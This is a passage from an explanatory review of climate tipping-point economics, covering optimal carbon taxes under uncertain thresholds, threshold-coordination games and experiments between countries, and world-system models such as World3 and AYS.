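which is true for any threshold above 1.88 °C. The planner spends 1% of output on avoiding a threshold at 2.5 °C and 4% on avoiding one at 2 °C. Avoiding a threshold at 1.8 °C would cost 5.8%, more than the loss itself, so the planner lets warming reach 3 °C. Spending is therefore highest for a threshold just above 1.88 °C and drops to zero just below it.

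When the threshold is uncertain, the planner chooses P to minimise the cost of the cuts plus 5% times the chance of crossing. In the table, "between" means every temperature in the range is equally likely to be the threshold.

| Threshold | Best peak | Spending on cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Known, 2 °C | 2.0 °C | 4% of output |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 °C | 3.0 °C | None |
| Known, 3.5 °C | 3.0 °C | None |
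| Between 2.5 and 4.5 °C | 2.7 °C | 0.4% |

The first two rows have the same average threshold, but uncertainty removes the reason to act. To be certain of avoiding the threshold, the planner would have to limit peak warming to 1.5 °C, which costs 9% of output, and cheaper cuts still leave a high chance of crossing it. Uncertainty has the opposite effect in the last two rows. A threshold known to be at 3.5 °C doesn't affect the best policy, but if it might be as low as 2.5 °C, some additional cuts are worthwhile as insurance. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers effort thus depends on where the threshold probably lies relative to the path the planner would otherwise choose.

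### Two reasons for a higher carbon tax

In the lake, the planner always knows whether a path will cross the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger point out that with a known threshold, the starting conditions alone decide whether crossing is optimal. Their own planner doesn't know the threshold and weighs each ton of emissions against a chance of tipping. The earlier condition for the best level of emissions can be rearranged so that the cost of one more ton is

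β · [D₀ + h·(D₁ − D₀) + h′·(V₀ − V₁)]

As before, D₀ is the harm from the ton without tipping, D₁ is the harm with tipping, h is the hazard rate, and V₀ − V₁ is the welfare lost through tipping. The second and third terms represent the two reasons for a higher tax.

Lemoine and Traeger call the second term the differential welfare impact. It accounts for the extra harm that a ton already in the air may do if the world tips. The third term, the marginal hazard effect, arises because the ton itself makes tipping more likely.

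The differential welfare impact is tiny in their results because it is multiplied by the chance of tipping in a single year. Suppose warming stands at a record 0.8 °C and rises by 0.02 °C a year, and the highest possible threshold, T̄, is 4.27 °C. The hazard rate is then 0.02/(4.27 − 0.8), or about 0.6%. Even if a ton did twice as much harm after tipping, this term would add only 0.6% to the cost of emitting it.

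It can even be negative, because after tipping, a ton can no longer do harm by making later tipping more likely.

The marginal hazard effect is larger because a ton that pushes the world over the threshold causes the whole welfare loss from tipping. A similar effect in later years, which is part of D₀, contributes even more. Models that fix the probability of tipping in advance omit these effects, which are most of the reason for a higher tax.

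### Moving the highest possible threshold from 3 to 9 °C

Lemoine and Traeger tested how much the tax depends on T̄. The table gives their results for the strongest kinds of tipping, on a path where the world happens never to tip.

| Highest possible threshold | Optimal tax in 2015, per ton of carbon dioxide | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | Up to $16.50 | Just above 2.5 °C |
| 4.27 °C (main case) | $13.50 to $14 | 2.8 to 3.0 °C |
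| No tipping | About $10 | 3.3 °C |

As T̄ rises to 9 °C, the tax and the peak approach the values without tipping.

The response is lopsided. Lowering T̄ from 4.27 to 3 °C changes policy more than raising it does, because the risk of a small step depends on the inverse of the distance that remains:

| Record warming so far | Risk from the next 0.1 °C, T̄ = 3 °C | T̄ = 4.27 °C | T̄ = 9 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
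| 0.73 °C | 4.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 2.5 °C | 20% | 5.6% | 1.5% |

At 2.5 °C, lowering T̄ by 1.27 °C adds more than 14 percentage points to the risk of the next step, while raising it by 4.73 °C removes only about 4 points. The planner anticipates these later risks, so the low bound already raises the tax in 2015.

Lemoine and Traeger's planner doesn't give up even when T̄ is 3 °C. Enough of the possible thresholds lie above the peak to make further cuts worthwhile, and the 2015 tax is about two thirds higher than in a world without tipping. In the simple example above, however, the planner gives up when T̄ is 2.5 °C. If Lemoine and Traeger had tested values below 3 °C, they might therefore have found a point at which a closer threshold lowers the tax, but their results don't show where it would be.

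### Why an uncertain Atlantic threshold can mean smaller cuts

Klaus Keller and co-authors have studied the AMOC in this way since 2000. In the 2004 model mentioned earlier, the AMOC's threshold is a level of carbon dioxide. In *What are reliable climate change strategies in the face of uncertain climate thresholds?*, McInerney and Keller (2005) summarise the outcome. If the planner knows all the parameters, avoiding the collapse is worthwhile even if it would cause a loss of less than 2% of world output. When the parameters are uncertain, the best emissions cuts are smaller.

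McInerney and Keller repeated the exercise with thousands of combinations of four uncertain quantities: the loss from a collapse (0 to 3% of output), climate sensitivity, population growth, and the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of output. The planner had to choose one path of emissions cuts for all the combinations.

| Policy | Emission cuts | Chance of collapse within 150 years |
|---|---|---|
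| No cuts | None | More than 1 in 3 |
| Highest expected welfare | Over 10% in 2005, rising to almost 30% after 150 years | Almost the same |
| Chance limited to 1 in 10 | More than 80% within 60 years | 1 in 10 |
| Chance limited to 1 in 100 | Close to 90% within 40 years | 1 in 100 |

The policy with the highest expected welfare barely reduces the risk of an AMOC collapse, probably because moderate cuts prevent one in only a few of the combinations. The AMOC survives without cuts in the mildest combinations and collapses despite them in the worst. Only very deep cuts prevent a collapse in most of the rest, and the planner considers them too expensive to justify avoiding a loss that averages 1.5% of output.

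This is consistent with Lemoine and Traeger's higher tax, because their tipping points change the whole climate system and do more damage. Their planner can also keep adjusting the policy, while McInerney and Keller's chooses once and never learns. McInerney and Keller expect that cheaper clean technology or a lower discount rate, both missing from their version of DICE, would justify larger cuts.

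They question whether expected welfare is the right criterion for such poorly known risks. Engineers who design dikes or nuclear plants usually set a maximum chance of failure and then look for the cheapest way to meet it, as in the last two rows of the table. With that approach, the planner can't abandon the safety limit because meeting it is expensive, but someone has to choose the acceptable risk.

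### Holding warming at the highest level known to be safe

A planner who learns which temperatures are safe by reaching them, as in Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel's 1996 paper, may hold warming for decades at the highest level reached so far.

Warming slightly past the record temperature risks tipping, while cooling slightly below it brings no comparable benefit. Suppose T̄ is 4.27 °C and tipping costs 5% of output. Warming from a record 2.0 °C to 2.1 °C then has a 4.4% chance of tipping, so the expected loss is 0.22% of output. If avoiding that 0.1 °C of warming costs less than 0.22% of output but more than the ordinary damage it prevents, the best choice is to stay at 2 °C until cleaner technology makes cooling worthwhile.

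The plateau disappears from Lemoine and Traeger's full model because, with delayed warming, holding temperature constant would usually require emissions to rise again. The delay also weakens the reason to stay at the record temperature. A ton emitted this year barely affects next year's temperature, so the jump in expected cost at the record is much smaller. Most earlier threshold models, including Tsur and Zemel's, leave out this delay.

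Wiskich (2019), in *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature*, nevertheless finds a long temperature plateau in a model with a delay between emissions and warming. Emissions rebound before and during the plateau, and the carbon tax falls as a share of output. Several differences from Lemoine and Traeger's model could explain this. Tipping multiplies climate damage by more than 30 in Wiskich's model, compared with about two to four in theirs, so avoiding a new record temperature is far more valuable in Wiskich's. Warming also follows emissions fairly quickly, with the largest effect after 20 years. Finally, to make the calculation manageable, Wiskich does not allow temperature to rise above its peak after a chosen date.

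The two studies together suggest that a plateau is possible but depends on a severe threshold and a fast climate response. It also requires tipping to be immediately visible, which is unlikely for an ice sheet.

### Saving for the loss

Cutting emissions isn't the only way to prepare for tipping. The planner can also save more, so that people have extra capital to live on if output falls. Rick van der Ploeg and Aart de Zeeuw discuss this precautionary saving in papers from 2017 and 2019. The value of an extra dollar saved is proportional to

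(1 − h)·u′(C₀) + h·u′(C₁)

where C₀ and C₁ are consumption without and with tipping, and u′ is the well-being that one more dollar of consumption provides. That extra well-being is larger when people are poorer. If it falls with the square of consumption, a 10% loss of consumption makes an extra dollar worth 23% more. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of tipping then raises the value of saving by about 0.23%, which has the same effect as adding 0.23 percentage points to the yearly return.

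The location of the threshold determines whether this motive exists. A planner who knows the threshold and stays below it has no loss to save for, while one who decides to cross a very close threshold is certain of the loss and saves the most. When the threshold is unknown, a lower T̄ raises the hazard rate and so strengthens the motive, as long as the temperature keeps reaching new highs.

Not every model produces extra saving. Wiskich assumes a constant savings rate, which rules it out. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the possibility of tipping lowers the optimal investment rate very slightly. The additional damage from tipping arrives slowly as the planet warms, rather than cutting output at once, which probably weakens the reason to save in advance. The extra saving is therefore largest when tipping causes a sudden loss of output.

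Saving also complements the carbon tax more than it replaces it. A larger capital stock makes the loss from tipping easier to bear but does not help prevent tipping. In a model like DICE, more capital increases output, and therefore emissions, unless the planner cuts emissions further.

### When the planner distrusts the probabilities

So far, the planner has treated the probability distribution of possible thresholds as reliable. Lemoine and Traeger also consider a planner who dislikes relying on such uncertain probabilities, an attitude called ambiguity aversion. This planner averages welfare with and without tipping, but gives the worse outcome more weight than an ordinary average would. The parameter γ sets the strength of the aversion, from 2 (none) to 100 (extreme).

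In theory, ambiguity aversion could either raise or lower the tax. If tipping is unlikely, the planner worries more about it and spends more to make it less likely. If tipping is probable and hard to prevent, the planner may prefer to spend less on prevention, because that spending would leave people even poorer if tipping happened anyway, and the planner now gives that outcome the most weight.

In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, the yearly hazard is small, so ambiguity aversion raises the tax, but only modestly. If tipping causes a medium-strength increase in climate sensitivity, going from no aversion to extreme aversion raises the tax by 6% in 2015 and 12% in 2050. If tipping weakens carbon sinks instead, the increases are 6% and 7%. Over the whole range of γ, the near-term tax changes by less than $2 per ton and peak warming by less than 0.2 °C. Lowering T̄ from 4.27 to 3 °C has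 a larger effect on the tax, so the planner's beliefs about the threshold's location matter more than the planner's aversion to ambiguity.

### The value of learning the location early

A planner who knows where the threshold is can spend money only when avoiding it costs less than crossing it. In the earlier example, with a cost of 4·(3 − P)² percent and a loss of 5%, this planner would avoid any threshold above 1.88 °C and ignore lower ones. The table compares the expected total of spending and losses with and without this knowledge.

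| Possible thresholds | Without knowledge | With knowledge from the start | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 °C | 4.3% of output | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 to 4.27 °C | 2.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 to 9 °C | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Information about the threshold's location is most valuable when the threshold is likely to lie near the planned path, and is worth little if most of the possible thresholds are so high that the planner would never reach them.

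Research that narrows the range of possible thresholds is more valuable before the world reaches that range. If the threshold lies between 1.5 and 3 °C and the planner learns its location only when warming reaches 2.5 °C, there is a two-thirds chance that the world has already crossed it. The value of the information then falls from 1.8% to about 0.9% of output. An early-warning signal that appears only near the threshold also has to leave enough time for emissions to fall.

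Learning can also lower the carbon tax. Wiskich compares a planner who notices tipping immediately with one who never finds out whether it has happened. Until the world tips, the first planner sets a lower tax than the second, who must allow for the chance that tipping has already happened.

In the model of Kübler and colleagues, a tax that tracks the tipping point does little better than a simple one. The welfare gain depends far more on whether any generation is allowed to lose. If none is, a simple tax on cumulative emissions raises total welfare by 0.42%. Without that requirement, the gain is 1.6%, but the first generations lose up to 5%.

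## Countries that share one uncertain threshold

The planners described so far choose emissions for the whole world. In reality, each country chooses its own emissions, pays for its own cuts and shares the benefits with everyone else, so it is tempted to free-ride on other countries' cuts. A threshold can weaken that temptation, but only if countries know fairly precisely where it is.

### Why a known threshold can hold countries together

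Economists usually describe climate negotiations as a prisoners' dilemma, in which all countries are better off if everyone cuts emissions, but each gains by not cutting. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a known threshold with a large enough loss beyond it changes the game. If countries have cut just enough to avoid the threshold, any country that cheats brings the whole loss on itself. Staying below the threshold is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country gains by changing its behaviour alone. Crossing it is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects the others to do nothing can't prevent the loss by itself. Countries therefore face a coordination game, in which they only have to agree on the better equilibrium, and a treaty can help them do that.

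*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes an experiment in which ten players buy poker chips for a common pool. Each chip represents a cut in emissions. A player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool pays €0.05 to each player, which represents the benefit of slower gradual warming. If the pool falls short of the threshold, every player loses €15.

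Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 chips and everyone buys 15. A player who drops one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €0.05 from the pool, plus the €15 because the group misses the threshold. Dropping all 15 saves €6 but loses €15.75, so no player gains by cheating.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 140 to 160 chips. The group can remove all risk by buying 160, or 16 each. But if one player buys one fewer expensive chip, the chance of the loss rises by only 5 percentage points. That costs the player €0.75 on average, less than the net saving of €0.95. Every player has the same incentive to buy fewer chips, so cooperation breaks down.

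| Possible thresholds | Added chance of loss from dropping one chip | Expected cost to the player | Expected cost to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | €15 | €150 |
| 145 to 155 | 10% | €1.50 | €15 |
| 140 to 160 | 5% | €0.75 | €7.50 |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3% | €0.50 | €5 |
| 100 to 200 | 1% | €0.15 | €1.50 |

For the group as a whole, dropping the chip saves only €0.50, so full protection is worthwhile in every row. For the individual player it is worthwhile only in the first two. In general, full protection is an equilibrium when

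X ≥ (c − b) · R

where X is the loss to each player, c is the cost of an expensive chip, b is what that chip pays back to its buyer, and R is the width of the range of possible thresholds. With these payoffs, R can be at most 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. If players care only about average payoffs, an equal chance of losing €10 or €20 deters cheating just as much as a certain loss of €15.

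### How large the loss has to be

Even a known threshold turns the problem into a coordination game only if the loss from crossing it is large enough. In Barrett's example with 20 countries, avoiding the threshold takes 600 units of emission cuts, and each further unit costs a country more than the last. Avoiding it is worthwhile for the group if the loss to each country is at least 50, but self-interest is enough to motivate the cuts only if that loss is at least 421. Between those values, the countries are still in a prisoners' dilemma. The gap exists because cuts also slow gradual warming, and each country ignores the benefit to the other 19.

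If the threshold lies somewhere between 590 and 610, the loss that justifies full protection for the group rises only from 50 to 55. Barrett reports that the loss at which self-interest is enough rises from 421 to 8,703, but the second figure appears to be a mistake. With Barrett's payoffs, no country gains by cheating once the loss exceeds 590. Barrett's formula would also give more than 8,400 however narrow the range became, although the result should approach 421 as the range narrows. For a range of 550 to 650, the required loss is 3,150. Uncertainty therefore still makes cooperation much harder, but a very small amount has less effect than Barrett's table suggests.

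A treaty can also discourage countries from leaving. Barrett shows this using the game from an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and co-authors, in which six players had €40 each and needed to contribute €120 in total. If they fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever money remained. The players couldn't communicate, and only half of the ten groups succeeded. Under a treaty, each would pay €20 and keep €20. If one player left, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them. The leaver would then have to pay the missing €36 or accept a 90% chance of losing all €40. Either way, the leaver would expect to end up with €4, instead of the €20 kept under the treaty.

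### What groups of students did

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran two versions of the chip game, one with a threshold of exactly 150 and one with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200. In 2014 they added the three narrower ranges. In all, 500 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and another €20 that could only cover losses. Before buying, each student proposed a non-binding group target and made a non-binding pledge of chips. After five practice rounds, they played once for real money.

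| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average chips per group | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 77 | 18% |

Behaviour changed where the theory predicted, between a range 10 chips wide and one 20 chips wide. With the range of 145 to 155, every group had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, and all but six were certain to avoid it. With the three wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%. Players promised slightly more as the range widened, but bought about half as much. They still bought more than the zero chips that pure self-interest implies, probably because the cheap chips cost so little.

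With only ten groups per version, the difference between eight successes and four is not statistically significant, but the two narrowest versions do differ significantly from the three widest.

### Repeated games and a demanding threshold

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a ten-round game because countries meet repeatedly and can see what others have done as well as what they promise. Groups of six faced a threshold that was either $120 or an unknown amount between zero and $240. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. A warning that the threshold was within 10% of $120 increased contributions. It also reduced the chance of the loss, but that reduction was not statistically reliable. A warning that the threshold was within 30% of $120 had no effect.

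Hurlstone, White and Newell got a partly different result in their follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. They recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups per version. The low threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what the group had, and the high one averaged 150, or three quarters.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that reached the average threshold |
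|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 50 to 150 | 80% |
| 150 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | 28% |

At the low threshold, uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because their range was narrower than in earlier repeated games. At the high threshold, more than a third of the groups fell short even though they knew exactly how much they needed to contribute. Groups succeeded less often with a known high threshold than with an uncertain low one, so cooperation depends on the threshold's location as well as its certainty.

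Other groups began with the range of 50 to 150 tokens and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 28 to 36% reached 150, about the same share as among groups that had faced the range of 100 to 200 from the start. An early warning may come too late if people have already planned for an easier target.

### How far laboratory groups resemble states

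The students had equal means and equal costs, while states differ greatly in both. In an experiment by Tavoni and co-authors, three poor players had to pay the maximum in the first three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. The rich players kept paying less, but groups succeeded much more often when players could announce what they intended to pay. Students also pay and lose their own money within about an hour, whereas a government that cuts emissions today may be preventing a loss that falls on other people a century later, so the threat of that loss probably motivates it less.

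Real uncertainty about thresholds is also much wider. The range of 145 to 155 chips is within about 3% of its midpoint, while estimates for the Greenland ice sheet run from 0.8 to 3.4 °C. But the laboratory cut-off depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of cuts. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, full protection would be an equilibrium even with the range of 100 to 200 chips. The experiments therefore support the mechanism, but they can't show how precisely scientists would have to locate a real threshold.

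*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) also uses several social-science frameworks to argue that deep uncertainty makes tipping points ineffective for triggering action or setting goals. But an uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

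States also have tools that the students lacked. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. Such penalties don't depend on knowing where a threshold is. A few states also have unusual influence. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives China and the United States as examples of emitters whose cuts may be necessary to avoid a threshold. Each might cut emissions out of self-interest if it were confident that enough others would too.

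### A shared carbon stock that can collapse

Countries can also cause a collapse when they know exactly how the system works. Harrison and Lagunoff (2015), in *Tipping Points and Business-as-Usual in a Global Carbon Commons*, model a shared stock ω of carbon that is still in the ground, soils and living things. Here the danger comes from running the stock down. A country's output is

y = c^θ · (ω − C)^(1−θ)

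where c is the carbon the country extracts and C is the total that all countries extract. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on extracted carbon as opposed to a healthy ecosystem. It differs between countries and changes randomly over time. The stock in the next period is

ω(t+1) = A · (ω − C − b)^γ, but never less than b

A and γ determine how well the stock regrows. If it falls to b, it stays there, and output remains low.

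Each country takes account of how depletion affects its own output but ignores the harm to others. In the version without a threshold, where b is zero, if a planner would extract a share φ of the stock in each period, n identical countries acting separately extract

nφ / (1 − φ + nφ)

If φ is 9%, two countries extract 17% of the stock between them, ten extract 50%, and fifty extract 83%.

Heavier extraction also moves the tipping point. The table shows this for A = 4, γ = 0.5 and b = 1, with countries extracting a fixed share of the stock.

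| Share extracted each period | Stock below which collapse follows | Long-run stock if it starts higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.9 |
| 9% | 1.2 | 13.4 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 45% | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| More than 50% | Any stock collapses | None |

Harrison and Lagunoff prove that national self-interest leads to collapse from any starting stock if there are enough countries and their economies depend almost entirely on extracted carbon for long enough. If that dependence, θ, always stays close to zero, a large enough starting stock is safe. The theorem covers only these two extremes, and between them the outcome can depend on how θ happens to change.

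The threat of collapse makes countries extract less while the stock is safely high. Once collapse is certain and close, they extract more, because carbon left in place no longer improves their future. For a time, an agreement can still save the stock. In the example, a stock of 2 collapses if countries extract 45% but recovers if they agree to extract 9%. That stock lies between the tipping point under an agreement and the one without it, a range Harrison and Lagunoff call a "negotiation window".

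In Barrett's model, a known threshold could have prevented the collapse. The results differ partly because Harrison and Lagunoff consider only strategies in which extraction changes smoothly with the stock. This rules out tacit agreements to change course abruptly at a particular level. Their result therefore describes what happens when countries don't coordinate, but doesn't show that coordination is impossible.

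### Coalitions that shrink as the world warms

Some countries may join a climate agreement while others stay out. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, let twelve world regions choose both their emissions and whether to join a single coalition. Members choose emissions that maximise their joint payoff, which they then divide, while each outsider maximises its own payoff. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Tipping doubles climate damage. Its yearly probability is zero up to 2 °C of warming and rises by 0.7 percentage points for each degree above that.

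If all regions belong to the coalition, the risk of tipping leads them to cut emissions sharply as soon as warming passes 2 °C. But the risk also makes it more attractive to stay outside and benefit from the members' cuts. India leaves when warming reaches 2 °C, around 2046. A region called Other Asia leaves after tipping occurs, which the simulation sets at 2060. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the other high-income countries stay in throughout. The regions that leave add more emissions than the remaining members' extra cuts remove, so the threat of tipping raises total emissions.

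A larger loss doesn't hold the coalition together either. When tipping raises damage by 150% instead of 100%, emissions fall further at first, but Other Asia leaves in 2056 and the Middle East in 2060, which offsets part of the cut. They may leave because the risk rises smoothly with temperature, so one region's emissions change it only slightly. In the chip game, one chip also changes the risk only slightly when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

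The threat raises total emissions in numerical results for one set of assumptions, but this has not been proved in general. Where several coalitions are stable, Cai and colleagues choose the one with the highest total payoff, which may be optimistic about cooperation. If damage rises more steeply with temperature, the European Union and the other high-income countries also leave the coalition for a time.

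Cai and colleagues also compare two ways to keep regions in the coalition. One gives members extra benefits, such as shared technology and lower tariffs, and the other penalises outsiders. When both are set at 0.6% of the benefits from production, they support coalitions of similar size. Penalties cut emissions more, but membership benefits leave the world better off overall. The benefit or penalty needed to keep all twelve regions in the coalition rises with temperature, and jumps when warming reaches 2 °C and when tipping occurs.

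## Thresholds in world-system models

The countries in these games and coalition models look ahead when they choose their emissions. In a world-system model, people only follow fixed rules, so a threshold can't change their behaviour before the world reaches it. The threshold determines which basin of attraction the simulated world ends up in. The boundary between two basins resembles the Skiba point in the lake model, except that it follows from the fixed rules rather than from a planner's choice.

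### Pollution in World3

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, has a stock of persistent pollution, which stands for long-lived substances such as heavy metals and pesticides. The environment absorbs this stock more slowly as it builds up. If X is the stock relative to its 1970 level, the time the environment needs to absorb half of it is

half-life = 1.5 · [1 + 0.04 · (X − 1)] years

The half-life is 1.5 years at the 1970 level and 16.5 years at 251 times that level. The table shows where the stock settles under a constant inflow. An inflow of 1 is the amount that would keep pollution at its 1970 level.

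| Inflow | Stock at which pollution settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 96 |
| 24 | 576 |
| 25 or more | None in the range the equation covers |

Doubling the inflow from 10 to 20 raises the pollution stock sixfold, and above 25 the stock outgrows the environment's ability to absorb it. This equation alone has no tipping point in the strict sense, because each inflow below 25 has only one resting level, and cutting the inflow always brings the stock back down. The danger comes from the rest of World3, where pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives after a delay of about 20 years. In a run from the 1972 book that starts with twice the natural resources, industry grows for longer, and pollution then causes the collapse.

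*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (Gazeau 2026) shows why a delay in the economy's response to waste matters. In this model, absorption levels off as waste accumulates, and waste slows economic activity. In one example, the environment can absorb at most 10 units of waste a year, and growth stops when the stock of waste reaches 8. If growth responds to waste immediately, activity settles at a level that produces about 6.2 units a year. Raising the stock at which growth stops from 8 to 16 increases this annual waste only to 7.6 units. Activity can keep producing more than 10 units a year only if growth ignores the waste, responds late or follows a path fixed in advance.

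### Carbon on land, in the air and in the ocean

Anderies and colleagues apply the same approach to carbon. Their model divides about 4,500 billion tons of it among the land (L), the air (A) and the upper ocean (O). With the total set to 1, the equations are

dL/dt = 2.5 · L · (1 − L/0.7) · [p(A) − r(A)] − α·L

dO/dt = 0.05 · (A − O)

A = 1 − L − O

Here p is photosynthesis, which brings carbon into plants, and r is respiration, which returns it to the air. The human drain α is the share of land carbon that people remove per (arbitrary) unit of time, for example by clearing and burning forest. More carbon in the air fertilises plants but also warms them, and heat reduces photosynthesis at a lower temperature than it reduces respiration. Once the air holds more than about 2,600 billion tons of carbon, roughly three times today's amount, respiration exceeds photosynthesis and the land loses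 carbon even without a human drain.

The model has two possible outcomes, land with vegetation and bare land. In the bare state, the air and ocean each hold half of the carbon. A few surviving plants can then spread only if

2.5 · [p(0.5) − r(0.5)] > α

The left-hand side is 0.40, so the land in the earlier example eventually recovers from a severe disturbance when the drain is 0.3 but stays bare when it is 0.5.

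Fossil fuels move this threshold because they add carbon to the total. In the same equations, 10% more carbon makes the bare state hotter and lowers the threshold by more than half:

| Total carbon | Drain above which bare land stays bare |
|---|---|
| 4,500 billion tons | 0.40 |
| 4,950 billion tons | 0.17 |
| 5,400 billion tons | Zero |

With a drain of 0.3, vegetation recovers from a severe disturbance in the first case but not in the second. The extra 450 billion tons is about 39 years of emissions at the 2022 rate. Without a severe disturbance, vegetation survives in both cases. Anderies and colleagues conclude that the world is still far from the point where the vegetated state itself would disappear, although they leave out permafrost and melting ice, which could bring that point closer.

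In another simulation, people release fossil carbon starting in 1900. In the standard version, they can release about 3,200 billion tons before the land collapses. Releasing the carbon 50% faster lowers this limit by only 3.5%. But if the ocean also absorbs carbon at a quarter of the standard rate and people clear 50% more land, the limit falls to about 1,900 billion tons.

Two runs on either side of that lower limit differ by about 45 million tons of carbon, roughly a day and a half of emissions at the 2022 rate. They stay almost identical until about 2100. The land then recovers in one run and loses nearly all its carbon in the other. Anderies and colleagues suggest that a long, steady loss of carbon from the land could be a warning sign, but they expect natural variation to make it very hard to detect.

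### When recovery takes too long

Below the threshold of 0.40, vegetation always recovers, but it may take a very long time. The rate at which sparse vegetation spreads over bare land is the difference between 0.40 and the drain, so its doubling time grows quickly near the threshold:

| Human drain | Doubling time of sparse vegetation |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 time units |
| 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 7.2 |
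| 0.35 | 15 |
| 0.39 | 111 |

Recovery from a great fire is even slower, because the fire releases so much carbon into the air that the surviving plants keep shrinking until the ocean absorbs some of that carbon.

van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems*, measured this delay. They simulated 500 sudden losses of land carbon, from slight to almost total, and counted a recovery as acceptable if it took less than 90 time units. With a drain of 0.02, the land recovered in time from all of them. The share then fell steadily and reached zero at a drain of about 0.31. Between 0.31 and 0.40, the land still returns to its original state after every disturbance, but never within the limit.

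The limit of 90 time units is arbitrary, and a longer one would move the point where timely recoveries reach zero closer to 0.40. But for the people living through it, a desert that lasts many generations is hardly better than a permanent one. The gradual fall in timely recoveries also gives an earlier warning than the size of the basin, which doesn't change until the drain reaches 0.40.

### Adding people and an economy

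Anderies and colleagues fix the human drain in advance. Nitzbon, Heitzig and Parlitz (2017), in *Sustainability, collapse and oscillations of global climate, population and economy*, let it grow and shrink with the population and the economy. Their model has five stocks:

- Land carbon grows through photosynthesis and shrinks through respiration and harvesting.
- Carbon in the air changes as land and ocean absorb or release it.
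- Fossil carbon underground shrinks as people burn it.
- Population depends on well-being. Death rates fall as well-being rises, while birth rates rise until well-being is worth $2,000 per person a year and then fall.
- Physical capital gains a quarter of output each year and loses a tenth of its value.

Energy comes from biomass and fossil fuels, and output is proportional to the energy people use. Well-being comes from consumption and, in some runs, directly from healthy ecosystems.

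In a version without fossil fuels, 500,000 people start on a forested planet. With the standard estimate of output per ton of biomass, the population reaches about one billion after 600 years. It then falls, but people still harvest enough to push the land into the desert's basin of attraction, and after about 1,200 years the planet is a desert without people. Halving the output per ton slows population growth, and about 200 million people then live alongside the forest indefinitely.

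A third outcome appears when well-being depends mostly on ecosystems. The population peaks at about 500 million after 1,500 years, falls as the forest shrinks, and grows again once the forest recovers. This cycle takes about 2,000 years and repeats indefinitely. It occurs only in a very small range of parameter values.

The version with fossil fuels starts with 162 million people. The outcome depends on the productivity of the biomass sector relative to the fossil sector:

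| Productivity of biomass relative to fossil fuels | Biomass share of energy at the start | Long-run state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Forests survive, but people die out as fossil fuels run out |
| 5% | About 15% | About 10 billion people live alongside forests |
| 11.25% | About a third | The land becomes a desert, and people die out |

In the last two cases, population, capital and output follow similar paths for about 800 years. In the third case, they then collapse within about 200 years. The economy shows no sign of the collapse beforehand, but the environment does, with temperature rising and vegetation declining from about year 300.

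These results do not forecast what biomass or fossil fuels will do. The model's only renewable energy source is biomass, so the population dies out when the biomass does. In the fossil-only runs, the land absorbs most of the emissions, and no level of fossil use that Nitzbon and colleagues tried turned it into a desert. The outcome depends on a threshold in the amount of carbon left on the land, so a model with stronger climate damage could rank these energy sources differently.

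### A carbon limit that is only a line

The AYS model is named after its three stocks: excess carbon in the air above the pre-industrial level (A), yearly economic output (Y), and knowledge of renewable energy (S). In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management*, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) use it to test which futures stay within chosen limits. Output grows by 3% a year minus a loss that rises with excess carbon, and growth stops when the excess reaches 350 billion tons. Renewables get cheaper as people gain knowledge by using them, but society also forgets some of that knowledge.

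Without new policies, the model has two possible long-run states. In the fossil state, excess carbon settles at 350 billion tons and output at $48 trillion a year, with no renewables. In the green state, excess carbon disappears and output grows without limit. Kittel and colleagues acknowledge that both are extreme.

They then set two limits. Excess carbon should stay below 345 billion tons, equivalent to about 450 ppm of carbon dioxide, and output should stay above $40 trillion, its level in 2000. Nothing happens to the climate or the economy in the model when a path crosses either limit. The fossil state exceeds the carbon limit by only 5 billion tons. If that limit were 355 billion tons, the fossil state would satisfy both limits, although every path in the model would be the same.

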